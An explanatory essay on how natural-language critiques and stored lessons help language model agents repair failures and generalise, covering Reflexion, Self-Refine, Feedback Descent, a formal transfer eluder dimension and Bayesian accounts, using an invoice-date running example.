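# Natural-language critique as feedback for language model agents: how a specific failure becomes a general lesson

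## The feedback loop: attempt, comparison, critique, lesson, next attempt

A language model agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, calling tools, running code or moving through a website until it finishes or runs out of tries. One way to reduce its mistakes is to give it feedback in ordinary language. A person or a program compares what the agent did with a correct result, a model writes down what went wrong and why, and the agent receives an instruction based on that explanation the next time it works. It is hard to judge how much an agent learns this way, because fixing one mistake is easily confused with learning a rule from it.

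### A date on an invoice

Suppose a company uses an agent to copy details from supplier invoices into its accounts, where every date has the form year-month-day. An invoice arrives from a supplier in Milan with "03/04/2026" at the top. The agent notes in its working that the invoice is from March 4 and enters "03/04/2026". A bookkeeper has already typed in the correct entry, "2026-04-03".

The actor is the model that does the task. It receives the task and its instructions and produces an attempt, which is one complete try with its recorded steps and result. The reference shows what the attempt should have been. Here it is the bookkeeper's entry, but it could also be a successful attempt, a test result or an expert's version.

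Comparing the two entries shows only that they don't match. To explain why, the reflector, a model (possibly the same one as the actor, under different instructions), receives the attempt and the reference and writes a critique. Here the critique might read: "The format is wrong; the accounts use year-month-day. The agent also took the 3 for the month. This invoice is from 3 April, so the day comes first." The confusion of day and month is easy to miss, because an agent that fixed only the format would enter "2026-03-04", which is correctly formatted but thirty days early. The misreading is visible in the note in the agent's working, which is a good reason to show the reflector the recorded steps as well as the answer.

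A critique concerns one attempt, while a lesson is a reusable instruction drawn from one or more critiques and meant for tasks the agent has not yet seen. A failure doesn't determine how general the lesson should be. The reflector could write "the first number is the day", or it could write "enter dates as year-month-day; before converting, use the supplier's country, or another date on the page with a number above 12, to work out whether the day or the month comes first". With the right format, either lesson fixes the Milan invoice, so retrying that invoice any number of times would not reveal the difference between them. But if a supplier in Texas then sends an invoice dated "11/05/2026", meaning November 5, the narrow lesson produces "2026-05-11", which is wrong, and the wider one produces the correct date, "2026-11-05".

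A store holds the lesson between the two invoices. It receives lessons from the reflector and supplies them to the actor. It may be a plain text file, a database, or a set of skill files, which are documents of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs them.

Companies run similar systems. *MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes an invoice pipeline in which a validator checks details such as date formats and sends doubtful documents to a person. When the reviewer corrects a field, the system keeps the old and new values, describes the error pattern, and revises the extraction instructions for later documents and for similar ones already in the queue. On a sample of 100 documents, accuracy was 92.5% without human corrections and 98.5% with them. These figures don't separate the reviewer's own corrections from improvements due to the revised instructions,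 so they are weak evidence of how well the lessons worked.

### What changes and what stays fixed

A lesson reaches the actor through its prompt, the text a model receives before it answers: standing instructions, the task, and anything from the store. The model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns that text into a reply. In the invoice example the weights never change. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, write the loop in a compact form that makes this visible. For a failed attempt it is

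$$\tau_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t, S_{t-1}), \qquad S_t = U(S_{t-1}, \tau_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the task at step $t$, $S_{t-1}$ is the store before that task, and $\tau_t$ is the attempt that the actor $\pi$ produces from the two. The update $U$ includes both the reflector's work and storing the result. The weights $\theta$ have no time index because they don't change. In this version $U$ takes only the failed attempt as input, but in the invoice example it would also take the reference.

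Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, call methods that work through the prompt temporary and changes to the weights permanent. Stored text blurs this distinction somewhat, because the same words can be added to the prompt every day for a year. Prompt optimisation improves a model's behaviour by rewriting its instructions without changing its weights. GEPA, for example, revises prompts based on records of attempts.

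Names for the parts vary. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call the actor a Generator, keep the word Reflector, and add a Curator that turns the Reflector's insights into short entries. Ordinary code, not a language model, then merges the entries into the store. Each entry has counters for how often it has proved helpful or harmful.

Any of these designs can use external feedback, which is information the model did not produce itself, such as the bookkeeper's entry. In self-critique, the model reviews its own work without that information. On the Milan invoice, self-critique might well catch the format error, since the instructions mention the format. The wrong month would be harder to catch unless the model considered where the supplier was.

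### Repair, transfer and cause

When an agent does better after a critique, the improvement may support any of three claims.

The repair claim is that a critique helps the agent fix the attempt that was critiqued. To test this, an experimenter gives the agent the Milan invoice again, along with the critique, and compares the result with that of an agent that retries without one. The comparison is needed because a model's output varies from run to run, so some retries succeed without a critique.

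The transfer claim is that a lesson helps on new tasks. To test it, the experimenter keeps some tasks out of the learning process and uses these held-out tasks only to measure the result. For the invoices, the experimenter would take a batch that neither the actor nor the reflector has seen and have the actor process it once with the lesson and once without it.

The narrower cause claim is that the lesson helps because of what the failure showed. Suppose the lesson halves the date errors on the held-out batch. A colleague who had never watched the agent fail might have achieved the same by suggesting "use year-month-day, and remember that some countries put the day first". Evidence for the cause claim has to show that the lesson works better than such advice.

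In practice, repair and transfer can each occur without the other. Zhao and colleagues found that experience from failures often fixed some of the failed tasks but rarely brought lasting gains on unseen ones, while *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) reports that a stored lesson can help with later tasks even when it failed to repair the task it came from. Writers often cite evidence of repair to support claims about transfer and cause. Evidence of repair is the easiest kind to collect because the experimenter needs only the task that the agent has just failed. The two papers from March 2023 that gave the loop its familiar form both measured repair.

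### Self-Refine and Reflexion

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model to revise a single output. The model writes a draft, writes feedback on it, and revises the draft using that feedback, for up to four rounds. In one example, the draft is a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The model writes feedback that the loop is slow and proposes the formula n(n+1)/2, then revises the program to use it. Earlier drafts and feedback stay in the prompt during these rounds, but nothing carries over to the next problem.

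Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven kinds of task, using models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. The gains were largest on tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as making a dialogue reply more engaging. They were 0.2 points or less in mathematics, where the models mostly could not tell whether an answer contained an error.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that tries the same task several times, using an Actor, an Evaluator, a Self-Reflection model and a memory. The Actor makes an attempt, and the Evaluator gives it a single numerical score, called a scalar reward. The Self-Reflection model reads the attempt, the score and the memory, then writes a short text on what went wrong. This reflection goes into the memory, which usually holds one to three of them, and the Actor reads the memory before starting the task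 over. The loop ends when the Evaluator accepts an attempt or the tries run out.

In one example from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, an agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up a mug from desk 1, which also had a lamp on it, then went to desk 2 and tried unsuccessfully to switch on a lamp there. In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that "the desklamp was found on desk 1". On the second try, it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and turned on the lamp.

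The agent did not follow the advice about the order of the search, which sounds like a general lesson. It still took the mug first and used only the lamp's location, which would not help in any other room. The critique clearly succeeded as a repair for this task, but it offers no evidence of transfer to other tasks. Neither does the overall result on ALFWorld, where the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks after repeated tries at each.

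Reflexion is best known for its score on HumanEval, which *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes as a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with hidden tests. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves with a single submission. Reflexion scored 91%, a record in 2023, against 80% for GPT-4 alone. By June 2026, the best single model in *The Capability Frontier* (2026) reached 97.4% on the Python part of HumanEval-X, a multilingual version of the benchmark, so Reflexion's score now matters mainly because of the method that produced it.

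It got there with tests. Before submitting anything, the agent wrote up to six unit tests of its own, ran its program against them, and reflected on the failures. Shinn and colleagues took the method apart on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into the language Rust:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflection | 60% |
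| Tests and reflection | 68% |

Reflection without tests did worse than no reflection, apparently because the agent could not tell when its program was already right and kept editing it. Tests without a written reflection added nothing, so the gain came from combining the two. The gain also depended on good tests. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16.3% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, and Reflexion scored 77.1%, below GPT-4's 80.1%.

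### Repair against a plain second try

Later experiments have given less support to the claim that reflections help agents repair failures, mostly by comparing reflection more carefully with plain retrying. In the original paper, agents that retried without reflections solved none of the HotPotQA questions (which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles) that they had failed at first. In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with GPT-4o-mini. Retrying with no memory raised success from 36% to 50% over five tries, while success with reflections reached 49%.

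They also compared Reflexion with memory-free retry, using three newer models on two sets of web tasks, with six tries per task. Reflexion did better in four of the six combinations of model and task set. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it raised GPT-5.4 nano from 39% to 55% but lowered GLM-4.7-FlashX from 50% to 46%. A reflection can direct the next try to the right correction, or it can keep the agent working from a wrong account of the failure when a fresh start would have led to another approach. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, found an extreme case in old Reflexion logs, where the task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine and all fourteen reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

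Repairing a failed attempt seems to work better when the feedback identifies the fault. *DecompGym* (2026) asks agents to design algorithms for large optimisation problems, and a judge explains why it rejects an attempt. Of the 119 problems that agents failed on their first attempt, one retry with reflection solved 94 and one fresh start solved 67. Many of the fresh starts failed because the agent claimed a solution was optimal without proving it, a mistake it would have been told to avoid if it had seen the judge's explanation. After ten attempts, the lead from reflection had shrunk from 27 problems to seven, so much of the critique's benefit was that agents solved problems in fewer attempts.

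### How the field divides the methods

Shinn and colleagues called their approach verbal reinforcement learning. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends the term to any method in which feedback in words shapes what an agent does, and sorts the methods by when the words take effect. Language can define the task before the agent starts, by stating the goal or what counts as success. It can guide the agent while it works, without changing the model's weights. Or it can be used to train the model, which changes the weights and so affects everything the model does afterwards.

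Their worked example is a coding agent. A bug report sets the goal, and error messages and the agent's own critique guide it from one patch to the next. Records of good and bad attempts may later become training data. The invoice agent fits the same scheme. The rule that dates must be written year-month-day defines the task, the critique and the stored lesson guide the work, and training on thousands of corrected invoices would change the model itself.

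The survey places Self-Refine and Reflexion in the middle group, which it subdivides by the source of the critique. Self-Refine is its standard example of self-critique. Reflexion appears under experiential memory, among methods that distil "reusable lessons" into lasting storage, although its experiments reused each reflection only on the task that produced it. The survey also credits Reflexion's 91% on HumanEval to "verbal self-reflection alone", which omits the role of the unit tests.

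## What a critique tells an agent that a score does not

In DecompGym, agents repaired more of their failures after reading why a judge had rejected their work than after starting over. One likely reason is that a critique can carry more usable information than the pass-or-fail verdicts that much of language model training relies on.

### Learning from a number

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score often comes from a simple program. In an example from RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, the task is to add up the primes below 20, and the reward is 1 if the answer is 77. For a programming task, the reward is 1 if the code passes all its tests.

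GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, compares several attempts at the same task. If the model makes $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the company with the Milan invoice trained its agent this way, and two of eight attempts at that invoice were correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. GRPO uses an attempt's advantage, a single number, to raise or lower the probability of everything the model wrote in that attempt, within limits on how far one update can go. An attempt that read the date correctly but got the format wrong receives the same −0.6 as one that entered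 the supplier's phone number. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the invoice.

Training on a pass-or-fail reward works because, over thousands of attempts, the steps that lead to success appear more often in the rewarded ones. It needs that many because each reward carries at most one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. When the model succeeds once in a hundred tries, the average falls to about 0.08 bits per attempt, since the result is nearly always the expected failure. According to an essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast, training extracts far more bits from each sample when the pass rate is higher.

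A model can also learn from complete demonstrations, which contain a great deal of information but take a lot of work to produce. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes written feedback as more informative than a score and easier to produce than a demonstration.

Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* argues that scoring every step would not be enough, because an agent still can't tell from a number what went wrong at that step or how to fix it. In its example, a judge likes a cake's ganache and wants more cherries throughout, but writes down only "4/5", so the baker will have to bake many more cakes to find out about the cherries.

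### Ruling out hypotheses

The cake example is persuasive, but it doesn't show how much faster the baker would learn from a full comment. To work that out, we need to measure the information in a text, and counting words won't do. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) measure it by what the text allows an agent to rule out.

In their model, an agent faces one fixed problem and acts repeatedly. An action can be a whole attempt or a single move in a game. After each action $a$, the agent receives feedback $o$ in words, but never sees the reward between 0 and 1 that the action earns. The agent has a set $\mathcal{H}$ of hypotheses, each of which describes the problem fully enough to determine the reward and feedback for every action. For a film recommender, a hypothesis might be that the user likes fantasy films made in this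 century.

A verifier is a function $\ell(a, o, \eta)$ that checks hypothesis $\eta$ against feedback $o$ on action $a$. It equals 0 if the hypothesis and feedback are consistent, and is positive, up to 1, if they conflict. Xu and colleagues compare it to a unit test because a hypothesis that passes has not been contradicted so far but could still be false.

They illustrate this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The agent guesses heads or tails and is told "match" or "miss". If it guesses heads and is told "match", the verifier rules out only 0, since that coin never lands heads. If it is told "miss", the verifier rules out nothing, because any of the coins can land tails. But if the feedback adds that the guess was too optimistic and the coin seems to favour tails, a verifier that can use the remark rules out 0.5, which "miss" alone would not do for the same guess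 and toss.

### The transfer eluder dimension

Xu and colleagues turn this into a measure of difficulty by adapting the eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013 for learning from rewards. Roughly, their version counts how many times in a row an agent can encounter an action whose value is still uncertain after all the earlier feedback. The lower the count, the more each piece of feedback reveals about actions the agent hasn't tried.

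More exactly, an action $a$ is $\epsilon$-transfer dependent on earlier actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ if, for every pair of hypotheses $\eta$ and $\eta'$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{O \sim f_{\eta'}(a_i)}\big[\ell(a_i, O, \eta)\big] - \ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i) \Big) \le \epsilon^2 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; |r_\eta(a) - r_{\eta'}(a)| \le \epsilon.$$

The left side treats $\eta'$ as the true hypothesis. Then $f_{\eta'}(a_i)$ is the feedback that action $a_i$ would bring, and the expectation measures how strongly that feedback contradicts the rival hypothesis $\eta$. The term $\ell^{\min}$ is the lowest expected loss that any hypothesis could reach on that action, and subtracting it removes the part due to noise. A small sum means that the feedback so far can't separate $\eta$ from $\eta'$. On the right, $r_\eta(a)$ is the reward that $\eta$ predicts for the new action. The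 new action is dependent on the earlier ones if, for every pair of hypotheses that the feedback can't separate, the predicted rewards differ by at most $\epsilon$. Otherwise, it is independent of them.

The transfer eluder dimension, $\dim_{TE}(\mathcal{H}, \ell, \epsilon)$, is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for some $\epsilon' \ge \epsilon$, each action is $\epsilon'$-transfer independent of all the actions before it. If the feedback is random text, the dimension is infinite.

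### A chain of five steps

The measure is easier to appreciate in a case with numbers. Suppose a solution is a chain of $L$ reasoning steps, there are $S$ possible choices for each step, and only one chain is right. Xu and colleagues work out how the dimension grows for different kinds of feedback. With ten choices and five steps, the orders of magnitude are:

| Feedback on each attempt | Growth | With S = 10, L = 5 |
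|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole chain is right | $S^L$ | 100,000 |
| Position of the first error | $S \times L$ | 50 |
| Correction of the first error | $L$ | 5 |
| The full correct chain | constant | 1 |

Suppose a task has five steps with ten choices at each, and only one of the 100,000 possible chains is correct. An agent that learns only whether it passed or failed has to search through whole chains, because an attempt with four correct steps fails just like one with none. If it also learns that the first error is at step 3, it can keep steps 1 and 2 and rule out one choice for step 3. With this kind of feedback, the agent needs only five short searches through ten choices each. A correction also gives the right choice for the wrong step, so each reply settles at least one more step without a search. A demonstration shows the whole correct chain, so the agent doesn't need to search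 at all.

These are growth rates, not exact counts of attempts. An agent that kept track of the choices it had ruled out would need at most 46 attempts if it learned the position of the first error, and at most six if it received corrections. The rates matter more for longer chains, since with ten steps the first row grows to ten billion and the second only to 100.

By far the largest drop in the table comes from learning where the error is, which a single number can convey. In another example from Xu and colleagues, the agent guesses a string of $L$ zeros and ones and learns which digits are right. The dimension is then 1, while learning from a single reward takes a number of tries that grows as $2^L$. So the advantage comes from informative feedback in general, and words are one way to give it. This also weakens the Stanford argument about scoring every step, at least for chains like the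 one in the table, where marking the first wrong step would give most of the benefit. Words still have a practical advantage, because nobody has to decide beforehand which facts about a failure the scoring system should record.

Xu and colleagues also prove that feedback in words is no harder to learn from than rewards, provided that it is discriminative. Feedback is discriminative if, whenever two hypotheses predict different rewards for an action, the verifier can use the feedback on that action to tell them apart by at least a fixed proportion of the difference in reward. Intuitively, an agent could always work out the reward from such feedback and ignore the rest. Feedback that isn't discriminative can also be very useful. If someone names the best action, the agent solves the problem in one step, even though the dimension can be infinite because the agent may not know what the other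 actions are worth. The dimension therefore doesn't set a minimum on how hard a problem is.

### When the assumptions fail

The guarantees depend on three assumptions: the true hypothesis is among those the agent considers, the agent interprets feedback correctly, and the feedback is unbiased.

If the agent's set of hypotheses doesn't include the true one, elimination can only lead to the wrong hypothesis that is least contradicted. In the proof, the agent may lose the full reward at every step where the true hypothesis is missing, so the proof no longer guarantees anything useful. For example, an invoice agent that considers only formatting mistakes will never conclude that it confused the day with the month, however many corrected dates it reads.

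The agent also has to judge how good an action would be if a given hypothesis were true. If that judgement is off by at most $\delta$, the guarantee weakens by an amount proportional to $\delta$ at each step.

Misread feedback and biased feedback have the same mathematical effect, since both make the verifier penalise the wrong hypotheses. Occasional errors that cancel out over many pieces of feedback do no lasting harm, but a bookkeeper who always puts the month first would, invoice by invoice, lead the agent to discard the correct reading of Italian dates. If the average error is at most $\Delta$, the guarantee worsens by a term of order $\sqrt{\Delta}$ that accumulates with every step. For small errors, $\sqrt{\Delta}$ is much larger than $\Delta$ (0.1 when $\Delta$ is 0.01), so even a slight bias could weaken the guarantee considerably.

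It is still unclear how often real critiques meet these conditions. Xu and colleagues checked ten games of Battleship by hand and found the true hypothesis among the model's candidates at about 96% of steps. But feedback in Battleship is always right because it comes from the rules of the game. Critiques written by a language model can be badly wrong, as in the old Reflexion logs, where fourteen reflections were about the wrong objects.

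### HELiX on Battleship and Minesweeper

The theory comes with an algorithm, HELiX, which keeps every hypothesis that fits the feedback about as well as the best-fitting one. If some action is best under all of them, HELiX takes it. In the coin example, tails is at least as good a guess as heads under all three hypotheses, so HELiX can guess tails without finding out which is true. If no action is best under all of them, HELiX picks the hypothesis that predicts the highest reward and acts on it. Either the agent gets that reward or the feedback gives a reason to drop the hypothesis.

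Xu and colleagues measure HELiX's performance by its regret, the total difference between the best possible rewards and the ones the agent earned. Over $T$ steps, regret grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}\sqrt{\dim_{TE}}$, leaving out a factor for the number of distinct hypotheses. The average regret per step therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving its bound takes sixteen times as many steps. Reducing the dimension $\dim_{TE}$ from 100,000 to 50 lowers the bound by a factor of about 45.

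A language model can't list every hypothesis, so the working version approximates by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet write three hypotheses about the game, propose an action for each, and score every action under every hypothesis. It then chooses among the actions by the same rule as before. Xu and colleagues compared this with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons to one hypothesis and acts on it. In Battleship, the agent had 20 shots to sink three hidden ships, and after each shot it learned whether it had hit a ship and, if so, what kind. In Minesweeper, it had 20 turns to uncover all the safe squares.

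HELiX earned more reward than plain prompting in both games. It also beat a version of itself that always followed the most promising hypothesis and never checked for agreement. But HELiX used about four times as many tokens as plain prompting in Battleship and 3.7 times as many in Minesweeper. Plain prompting did not get the same token budget, so some of the improvement may come from extra computation. The experiment is evidence that keeping several hypotheses helps an agent use feedback. Because HELiX and plain prompting received identical feedback, it does not show how either would have done with only a score.

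### Explanations against verdicts

*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) provides a more direct test by running the same system with and without explanations. Its starting point is that a judgement of which of two results is better conveys at most one bit, while the reasons for that judgement, which the evaluator often already has, are discarded.

Feedback Descent improves a piece of text, such as a prompt, a program or the code for a drawing. A language model proposes a new version, and an evaluator compares it with the best one so far, judges which is better and explains why. For a drawing of a unicorn, the explanation might be that the legs should connect to the body. The method keeps the better version and adds all the explanations, including those for rejected versions, to the prompt for the next proposal. The model's weights stay fixed.

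The name refers to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which calculates the direction in which each weight should change. A method that receives only scores has to find that direction by trial and error, which takes longer when there are more things to vary. Lee and colleagues argue that a critique supplies an approximate direction. They prove that this gives a large advantage under idealised conditions, but present the proof as motivation because critiques can be vague or contradict each other.

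One experiment searches for drug-like molecules that bind to a given protein. A simulator estimates the binding, and the score combines that estimate with a measure of how drug-like the molecule is. Stanford AI Lab's article compares two candidates for one protein, a molecule that scores 5.04 and the heart drug metoprolol, which scores 4.24. The scores show only that the first is better overall. The detailed feedback shows that it is more drug-like but binds less well, because it lacks a basic amine, a chemical group that would let it form a bond with the protein. A chemist would therefore keep the first molecule's frame and add an amine, a change that can't be inferred from the two scores.

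Lee and colleagues ran the search on six proteins with different kinds of feedback:

| Feedback to the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Verdict and explanation | 9.91 |
| Verdict only | 8.17 |
| None (many independent proposals, best one kept) | 8.13 |
| Explanations shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

The verdict alone barely helped, and explanations for other molecules led to worse results than no feedback. This is good evidence that the content of the explanations mattered, not just the repeated revision. The best molecules scored slightly higher on average than the best in a database of about 260,000 compounds (9.89). REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method designed for this kind of search, averaged 8.90 and needed 3.8 times as many simulator runs.

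The size of the effect is less certain. Nearly half of the gap between the first two rows comes from a single protein. Lee and colleagues tried partial shuffling on three proteins, and on two of them, shuffling a quarter of the explanations did more damage than shuffling half, which suggests that the results vary a good deal by chance. The feedback was also unusually rich, including computed chemical properties and similar compounds from databases, none of which is in REINVENT's score. As with the reasoning chain, the experiment shows that more information helps but can't separate the value of an explanation from that of the data in it.

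Lee and colleagues also compared Feedback Descent with GRPO, using the small model Qwen3-8B and equal numbers of attempts. On held-out questions from four benchmarks, prompts from Feedback Descent averaged 62.4 points and GRPO averaged 51.1. This comparison is harder to interpret because, besides using different feedback, Feedback Descent rewrites a prompt while GRPO adjusts the model's weights. Feedback Descent nearly tied with GEPA, another prompt optimiser, scoring higher on two of the benchmarks and lower on the other two.

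### Karpathy's review stage

The best-known informal version of the argument is a May 2025 post on X by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, which *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) reprints. Karpathy wrote that pretraining gives a model knowledge and that finetuning, including reinforcement learning, gives it habits. Both change the model's weights. A lot of human learning seemed to him more like taking notes: a person figures something out while working on a problem and remembers it in explicit terms for next time. He suggested that models could write such notes into their own instructions, and called the idea "system prompt learning". He argued that it would need less data than reinforcement learning because a review of an attempt is "a significantly higher dimensional feedback channel" than a reward.

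In July he returned to the idea and described the steps. According to the summary in *Missing learning loop for LLMs* (2025), a model would make a few attempts, review them together with their results, and write explicit lessons into a database. Later training could move the lessons into the weights, much as sleep is thought to consolidate human memories. He did not expect this process to replace reinforcement learning, which he thought would keep growing substantially, The Decoder reports.

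Karpathy offered no experiment, and Reflexion had already used written reviews in 2023, though only to retry the same task. Xu and colleagues' proofs and the molecule experiment provide good support for his claim that a review carries more information than a reward. They provide much less support for his other claim, that the notes would hold general strategies for problems new to the model.

### The next invoice

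Xu and colleagues' main results, including their ranking of feedback, apply to an agent that retries a single problem. The bookkeeper's entry, "2026-04-03", is a full demonstration, the kind of feedback they rank highest, and it settles the date on the Milan invoice at once. It barely helps with the Texas invoice, because it doesn't explain why the 3 is the day. A critique that mentioned the supplier's country would help more with that invoice, even if the agent still had to work out the Milan date itself.

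They extend the analysis to tasks that change from one step to the next. But each hypothesis must then cover all the tasks, so "day first in Italy, month first in the United States" would have to be among the agent's candidates before the first invoice arrived. The critique of the Milan invoice would also fit equally well with a rule that only this supplier puts the day first, or that every supplier does.

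## How a model gets from one failure to a general rule

The Milan invoice shows that the agent should have entered "03/04/2026" as "2026-04-03". It doesn't show which other dates the agent should read the same way. A reflector could draw any of these rules from it:

| Rule | A later invoice that causes trouble |
|---|---|
| Write "03/04/2026" as "2026-04-03" | The same supplier, "05/06/2026": no answer |
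| This supplier puts the day first | Another supplier in Milan: no answer |
| Italian suppliers put the day first | A supplier in Lyon: no answer |
| Every supplier puts the day first | The supplier in Texas: wrong date |
| The supplier's country decides the order | An American firm's Milan office that puts the month first: wrong date |
| Always check formats | None |

The first three rules are too narrow to cover the later invoice, so the agent keeps its old habit of putting the month first. The fourth does more damage because it causes an error on the Texas invoice, which the old habit would have got right. The fifth is the most useful, though it still has exceptions. The last one doesn't determine what the agent should enter, so no invoice can contradict it.

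*Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2022) gives a smaller example. Given the sentence "The coffee is too hot", someone writes "The, too, hot". The task could be to list the words that contain a T or the words with three letters. More examples would show which, and five were usually enough in the paper's tasks. An agent with a single failure doesn't have those extra examples, so something other than the failure must lead it to choose one rule over the others.

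### Knowledge from training

The main explanation is that the model's training does this. The text it learned from contains a vast number of dates, along with explanations that Italians write the day first and Americans the month. It contains very little about suppliers with a private date order. Training therefore gives the model a prior, which is a probability for each rule before it sees the failure. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the evidence:

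$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

Here $h$ is a candidate rule, $D$ is the bookkeeper's entry for the Milan invoice, and $P(D \mid h)$ is the chance of seeing that entry if the rule is true. Suppose there are only three candidates. The numbers in the two middle columns below are invented, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Rule | Before the failure | Chance of the entry | After the failure |
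|---|---|---|---|
| Every supplier puts the month first | 60% | 1% | 1.6% |
| The country decides the order | 38% | 95% | 93.5% |
| Only this supplier puts the day first | 2% | 95% | 4.9% |

The first rule is the agent's old habit, and the 1% allows for a mistake by the bookkeeper. One failure almost eliminates that rule, but it doesn't help distinguish between the other two, because the entry is equally likely under both. The country rule is still 19 times as probable as the single-supplier rule, as it was before the failure.

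A learner that knew nothing about national conventions might give each of those two rules a probability of 20%. After the failure, each would rise to about 49%, and the learner would need an invoice from a second Italian supplier to bring the country rule to about 99%. In practice it would need many more invoices, because it would also have to consider rules about cities that begin with M or invoices sent in spring. On this account, a model can generalise from one case because it has already learned from many others.

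It is hard to check this in a commercial model, because nobody outside the company knows exactly what the model learned from. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, got around the problem by writing all the training text themselves. They trained small language models on nine million text games in which a player has to get past obstacles such as a locked chest. A key normally opens the chest four times in five. For a minority of chests the lock has changed, so the key never works and the player needs another tool, such as a hammer. A failed try looks the same in both cases. If a share $\nu$ of the locks has changed, the probability that this one has, after $k$ failures of the key, is

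$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}.$$

When 5% of the locks had changed, the formula gives 21% after one failure and 57% after two, and the models put 22% and 56% of their probability on the hammer. When 30% had changed, the formula gives 68% after one failure, and the models put 67% on the hammer. So the same failure led to different conclusions, depending on what the models had learned beforehand.

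This is strong evidence that training text can give a model a prior and an appropriate reaction to failure, but weaker evidence about how models reach new rules. The player in the training games switched tools with exactly the probability in the formula, so the models could succeed by imitating a player that already reasoned correctly. The models also chose between two tools and never had to put a rule into words.

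Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that, with 5% of locks changed, reinforcement learning then lowered the share that went to the hammer after one failure from 22% to 10% and raised the share after two failures from 56% to 77%. These are better decisions, because trying the key a second time is the better bet, but the shares no longer match the probabilities. Commercial models also go through reinforcement learning, so how readily they give up a habit after one failure may depend partly on what that training rewarded.

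### When a narrow rule is the better guess

Bayes' rule sometimes favours a narrow rule over a more general one. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, give the example of a list that contains Austin, Dallas and Houston. "US cities" fits the list, but most people would guess "Texas cities", because it would be a strange coincidence for three random US cities all to be in Texas. If examples are drawn at random from the $|h|$ members of the set that a rule covers, the probability of $n$ particular examples is $1/|h|^n$. Padmanabhan and colleagues count seven powers of two and fifty even numbers between 1 and 100. The number 16 alone therefore favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 7 to 1, and the list 2, 16, 4 favours it by about 364 to 1.

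This could change the answer for the invoices. Suppose the company has twenty Italian suppliers, and a manager picks the Milan invoice as an example of a document that needs the day first. The manager had only one supplier to pick from if the rule covers just this supplier, but twenty if it covers all the Italian ones. That favours the narrow rule by 20 to 1, which cancels the 19-to-1 advantage that the country rule had from the prior. The argument doesn't apply if the invoice just arrived in the post, because the invoice would have arrived under either rule. A reflector therefore has reason to generalise more narrowly from a failure that someone selected than from one that just happened.

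Padmanabhan and colleagues tested five models, the strongest being GPT-4o. When the models answered directly, they showed little of the human preference for narrow rules. The preference appeared when the prompt listed the properties of each number or city, and on numbers GPT-4o then came very close to people's judgements. The models seem to have known the relevant properties without using them to compare rules. A reflector that has to write out several candidate rules before choosing one might therefore choose a different lesson, although this experiment didn't involve lessons.

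### Short lessons and general lessons

In a 2026 post, *We Should Take Text Optimization More Seriously*, Yoonho Lee, also the first author of *Feedback Descent*, gives another reason to expect general rules from written feedback. Lee argues that a short description that covers many cases is more likely to capture something real than a long list of exceptions. A few sentences can't hold hundreds of memorised answers. They also don't need to contain much, because the model already has broad knowledge from pretraining. Lee calls good updates "compact patches to a pretrained world prior".

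*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) turned this idea into a mathematical guarantee, and Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, extended it to smaller sets of examples. For a prompt $p$ and $m$ examples, a typical guarantee has the form

$$R(p) \le \hat R(p) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(p)} + \ln\frac{m}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

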